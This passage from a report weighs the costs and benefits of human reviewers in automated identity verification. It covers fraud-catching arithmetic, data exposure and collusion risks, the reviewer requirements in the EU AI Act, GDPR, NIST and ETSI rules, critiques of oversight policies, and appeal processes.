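Vaccaro and colleagues add that even where AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Issuing a passport to a fugitive could be such an error. To justify review on those grounds, a service would need to know how many of the software's false accepts its reviewers stop.

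## What human review costs and why rules require it

Even when a reviewer stops some of the frauds that the software would have accepted, the drawbacks of human review can outweigh that benefit. The service pays for staff time, honest applicants wait or get refused, and more people see their documents. Some services employ reviewers anyway because a law or technical standard requires a person at some point in the check.

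### The price of one more fraud caught

Microblink's *Manual Review* puts the cost of a case at minutes of an analyst's time, and the applicant's wait at hours to days. Microblink sells software that reduces the need for reviewers, and it gives no data for either figure. The calculations below therefore rest on assumptions, which a service can replace with its own numbers:

- A review takes three minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, so each review costs $1.50.
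- Each honest applicant whom a reviewer refuses costs the service $50 in lost business.
- One applicant in 100 is a fraud.

If a share e of accepted applicants are frauds and reviewers catch a share r of them, the service pays for 1 / (r × e) reviews for each extra fraud they stop. Out of 10,000 applicants, DVS 5, one of the document products in the US government's rally, would accept about 9,850, including 14 frauds. If reviewers caught half of those frauds, stopping each one would take about 1,430 reviews. If they also refused 5% of the genuine documents, they would turn away 71 honest people for each fraud they stopped.

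The table uses the same assumptions about reviewers for DVS 6. For faces, it uses Shufti's reported error rate and the assumption that reviewers catch 79% of the accepted impostors and refuse 6% of genuine applicants.

| Software | Reviews per extra fraud stopped | Staff cost | Honest applicants refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS 5 (documents) | 1,430 | $2,100 | 71 | $5,700 |
| DVS 6 (documents) | 21,800 | $33,000 | 1,090 | $87,000 |
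| Shufti (faces) | 627,000 | $940,000 | 37,600 | $2.8 million |

A bank that loses $10,000 to each fraudulent account would save money by reviewing DVS 5's acceptances but lose money by reviewing DVS 6's. Whether review saves money also depends heavily on the share of applicants who present fakes, which services rarely know. With DVS 5, the total cost per fraud stopped would fall to about $1,100 if that share were 5% and rise to about $58,000 if it were 0.1%.

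Wages are the smaller part of the total in every row. A reviewer who refuses 5% of genuine applicants turns one away for every 20 reviews, and those 20 reviews cost $30 in wages. Wrongful refusals therefore cost more than wages if each one costs the service over $30. A service could reduce that cost by asking for a second document before refusing an applicant it has doubts about.

Reviewing refusals is far cheaper. In the earlier example, the software refused 1,485 honest applicants and 100 frauds. Reviewers with the Sydney passport officers' error rates would clear 1,396 of the honest applicants and 14 of the frauds. At $1.50 each, the reviews would cost about $1.70 per honest customer recovered. They would pay for themselves unless each fraud cost the service more than about $4,800.

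### Waiting and exposure

These totals leave out people who give up while they wait. Microblink says that many do, and that genuine applicants are more likely to leave than fraudsters, who have more reason to be patient. That is plausible, but even without that difference most people who leave would be genuine, because nearly all applicants are. If reviewing every acceptance made 5% of honest applicants leave, the service would lose about as many customers to waiting as to the wrongful refusals assumed for documents.

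Microblink also says that in a service that is performing poorly, most reviews happen because the image was too poor to assess or the software did not recognise the document. Asking the applicant for another picture would settle many of those cases in seconds. This advice is sound, although the company has an interest in giving it.

Review also gives staff access to names, addresses and pictures of identity documents, and the service has to keep those pictures until someone has reviewed them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had compromised a customer service contractor and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the images to review appeals about users' ages.

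Staff can also help fraudsters deliberately. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* warns that collusion is possible whenever staff take part in decisions, and requires controls to detect and prevent it. ETSI's *TS 119 461* (2025), a European standard for checking identity remotely or in person, recommends assigning documents to reviewers at random. That would make it harder for a fraudster to reach a reviewer they had bribed.

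### What the rules require

Two EU laws and two technical standards show how differently rules can treat the reviewer.

| Rule | When it calls for a person | Evidence it requires that the person is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | When a high-risk system is in use; two people for remote biometric identification | None |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | When someone challenges certain significant automated decisions | None |
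| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Before refusing someone because of a database search; optional for most other checks | A yearly assessment with no pass mark |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | When a remote applicant shows a physical card without digital data | Tests against goals that the provider sets |

#### The AI Act

The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The system's design must let overseers understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

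Most identity checks fall outside this requirement. The Act's list of high-risk systems excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. Recital 17 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) contrasts one-to-one verification with remote biometric identification, which can process many people's biometric data without their active involvement.

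Remote biometric identification identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. An organisation using it may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. It is unclear whether the rule covers a passport office that searches its database for duplicate applicants, because someone who submits a photograph is arguably actively involved.

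The two confirmations need not be very independent. Recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Two people who have seen the software's answer may both follow it when it is wrong.

The text does not specify how accurate an overseer has to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the operator has an override button and has taken a course, but measuring how often the operator overrides a correct answer would require an experiment.

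These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act that date covered only systems already in use, so an agency buying a new one should probably plan for 2027. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has separate terms for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems.

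#### The data protection regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies more broadly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a bank account could well qualify.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on biometric data used to identify someone.

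Article 22 therefore requires neither a reviewer for every applicant nor evidence that the reviewer decides well. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, but it gives no error rate.

#### The US guideline

NIST's guideline, by Temoshok and colleagues, mostly treats people and software as alternatives. It lists visual inspection by trained staff and automated validation as separate acceptable ways to check a document, and does the same for comparing faces.

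NIST sets maximum error rates for software but no minimum score for human reviewers. Document software must accept no more than 10% of fakes and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents. One-to-one face matching software may wrongly match no more than 1 pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject no more than 1 in 100. Providers must publish the test results. Reviewers need training, an assessment and a yearly reassessment, with more training if necessary. The provider must document how it assesses them and show this to client organisations on request.

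A practical reason not to hold people to the software's limit for faces is that testing them would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that their false accept rate was below 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to judge about 30,000 mismatched pairs without a mistake. At five seconds a pair, that would take more than 40 hours. The document limit would be much easier to apply, because a reviewer who caught all 29 fakes in a test would have shown, with the same confidence, a false accept rate below 10%. A second test, on genuine documents, could measure false rejects.

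When software searches a database for existing customers who resemble an applicant, NIST requires a person to confirm any match before the provider can refuse enrolment because of it. The applicant might, for example, have a twin who already has an account. NIST lets such software wrongly flag up to 1 search in 1,000, so a service with a million applicants could flag 1,000 people by mistake. A reviewer who cleared most of them would help many legitimate applicants. But Australian passport officers who reviewed similar search results every day were right on only 48% of them, and training and an annual assessment may not be enough to fix that.

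#### The European standard

ETSI allows a remote service to do without a human reviewer only if it reads digital data from the document, such as the data on a passport's chip, and matches the face by software. If the applicant holds a physical card up to a camera, a person must take part in the check. Yet a purely manual remote check reaches only ETSI's Baseline level of assurance, not the higher Extended level, so ETSI does not fully trust either people or software to judge a card on camera.

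ETSI accepts that checking a card remotely is harder than checking it in hand, but allows manual review at the Baseline level if the reviewer's specialist skills and tools make up for this. Hardly any published research shows that they do. Other requirements fit the evidence better. Reviewers must have enough time and decent working conditions, refresh their training every year, and compare faces using a fixed list of features. Remote applicants must show the document on video, and the check must cover at least three security features, two of which change with the viewing angle.

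For faces, the standard permits two ways of combining people and software at the Extended level. The provider can run both checks in parallel and abort if they disagree, so an applicant passes only if both accept. Or it can send people only the cases in which the software finds no reliable match, so an applicant passes if either accepts. The first method lets through far fewer fraudulent applicants, while the second exposes the service to the reviewer's mistakes however good its software is.

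ETSI's rule comes closest of the four to requiring evidence of accuracy. Every provider must state goals for false acceptance and false rejection and regularly test its performance against them, including in manual checks. But the provider chooses the goals, and if it tests only the whole process, it could overlook a poor reviewer because the software performs well.

### Do oversight rules assume too much?

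Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

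Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The first flaw applies only partly to identity checks, because people can spot many of the software's face-matching errors, though they also reverse many of its correct decisions. Working conditions matter too. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

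His second objection is harder to answer. A vendor whose software passes 14% of fakes can call its service human-supervised without showing that its reviewers catch any of them, and the label may reassure a buyer or regulator. When a fraud gets through, the vendor can blame the reviewer. A rule that requires a reviewer but doesn't require testing the reviewer makes both easy.

EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from an EU-funded border technology project, calls human oversight of biometric identification at borders appropriate, provided that reviewers get the tools, training and algorithmic support to do it properly. That seems right, but most face-matching courses have had little effect, so any training requirement should include a test of whether the training worked.

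### Reasons that don't depend on average accuracy

A reviewer can use information that the software lacks. An applicant may have changed their name, moved house recently or become homeless, and a program that compares a card with a record detects only a mismatch. NIST recommends offering such people a trusted referee, a trained member of staff who can weigh other evidence. Microblink argues that software detects forgeries better than people do, but accepts that people are good at this kind of judgement. A reviewer who sees only the same card and selfie as the software doesn't have this advantage.

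People might also notice a new kind of fraud before anyone has trained software to find it. A reviewer may see the same living room behind five applicants, or an identical scratch on two cards. NIST recommends manual review to catch errors in the automated detection of manipulated images. But people often miss what they are not expecting, as most did with the blended photographs in the campus experiment.

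Spotting new fraud may also take much less review than checking everyone. A specialist team could examine a random sample of acceptances and every confirmed fraud, then pass what it learned to the people who maintain the software. This works only if the suspect documents reach the team, which often did not happen at US Customs and Border Protection.

Accountability is another argument for review. When a trusted referee takes part, NIST requires a record of who they were, what evidence they saw and what they decided, with reasons for any refusal. An applicant can challenge reasons more easily than a similarity score. But Green's objection applies here too, because naming a reviewer does little good if the organisation gave them a task they could not do or too little time to do it.

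### Correcting errors and hearing appeals

Human review can correct errors or give people a right of appeal, and each purpose needs different evidence. A service has reason to keep reviewers for error correction only if it can show that they pass the break-even test on its own software's decisions and that a stricter match threshold would not do as well for less money.

An appeal can be worth offering even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy. Someone whom a machine has wrongly locked out of their bank account or benefits has a claim to be heard, however rare such mistakes are. But the appeal must be able to correct the mistake, so the reviewer must have the power to change the decision and should be able to consider new evidence. The service should know how long appeals take, how often they reach the right answer and how many wrongly refused people never appeal.

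That last number could be large. Suppose 30% of the 1,485 honest applicants in the earlier example appeal, and reviewers accept 94% of them. About 420 people get in, and more than 1,000 remain locked out. If the service reviewed every refusal without being asked, about 1,400 would get in. A right that depends on the applicant asking for it may therefore do little for people who don't know about it or can't wait. Green also criticises reliance on human intervention after the fact.

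Appeals also attract fraudsters. If all 100 fraudsters in that example appealed, they would make up about 18% of the cases reviewed, compared with 6% if the service reviewed every refusal. Two of GAO's invented applicants for health insurance got through in a similar way.

NIST requires providers to assess whether their redress procedures resolve complaints. A service could do this by planting known cases among its appeals, including both genuine applicants whom the software wrongly refused and frauds whom it rightly refused.
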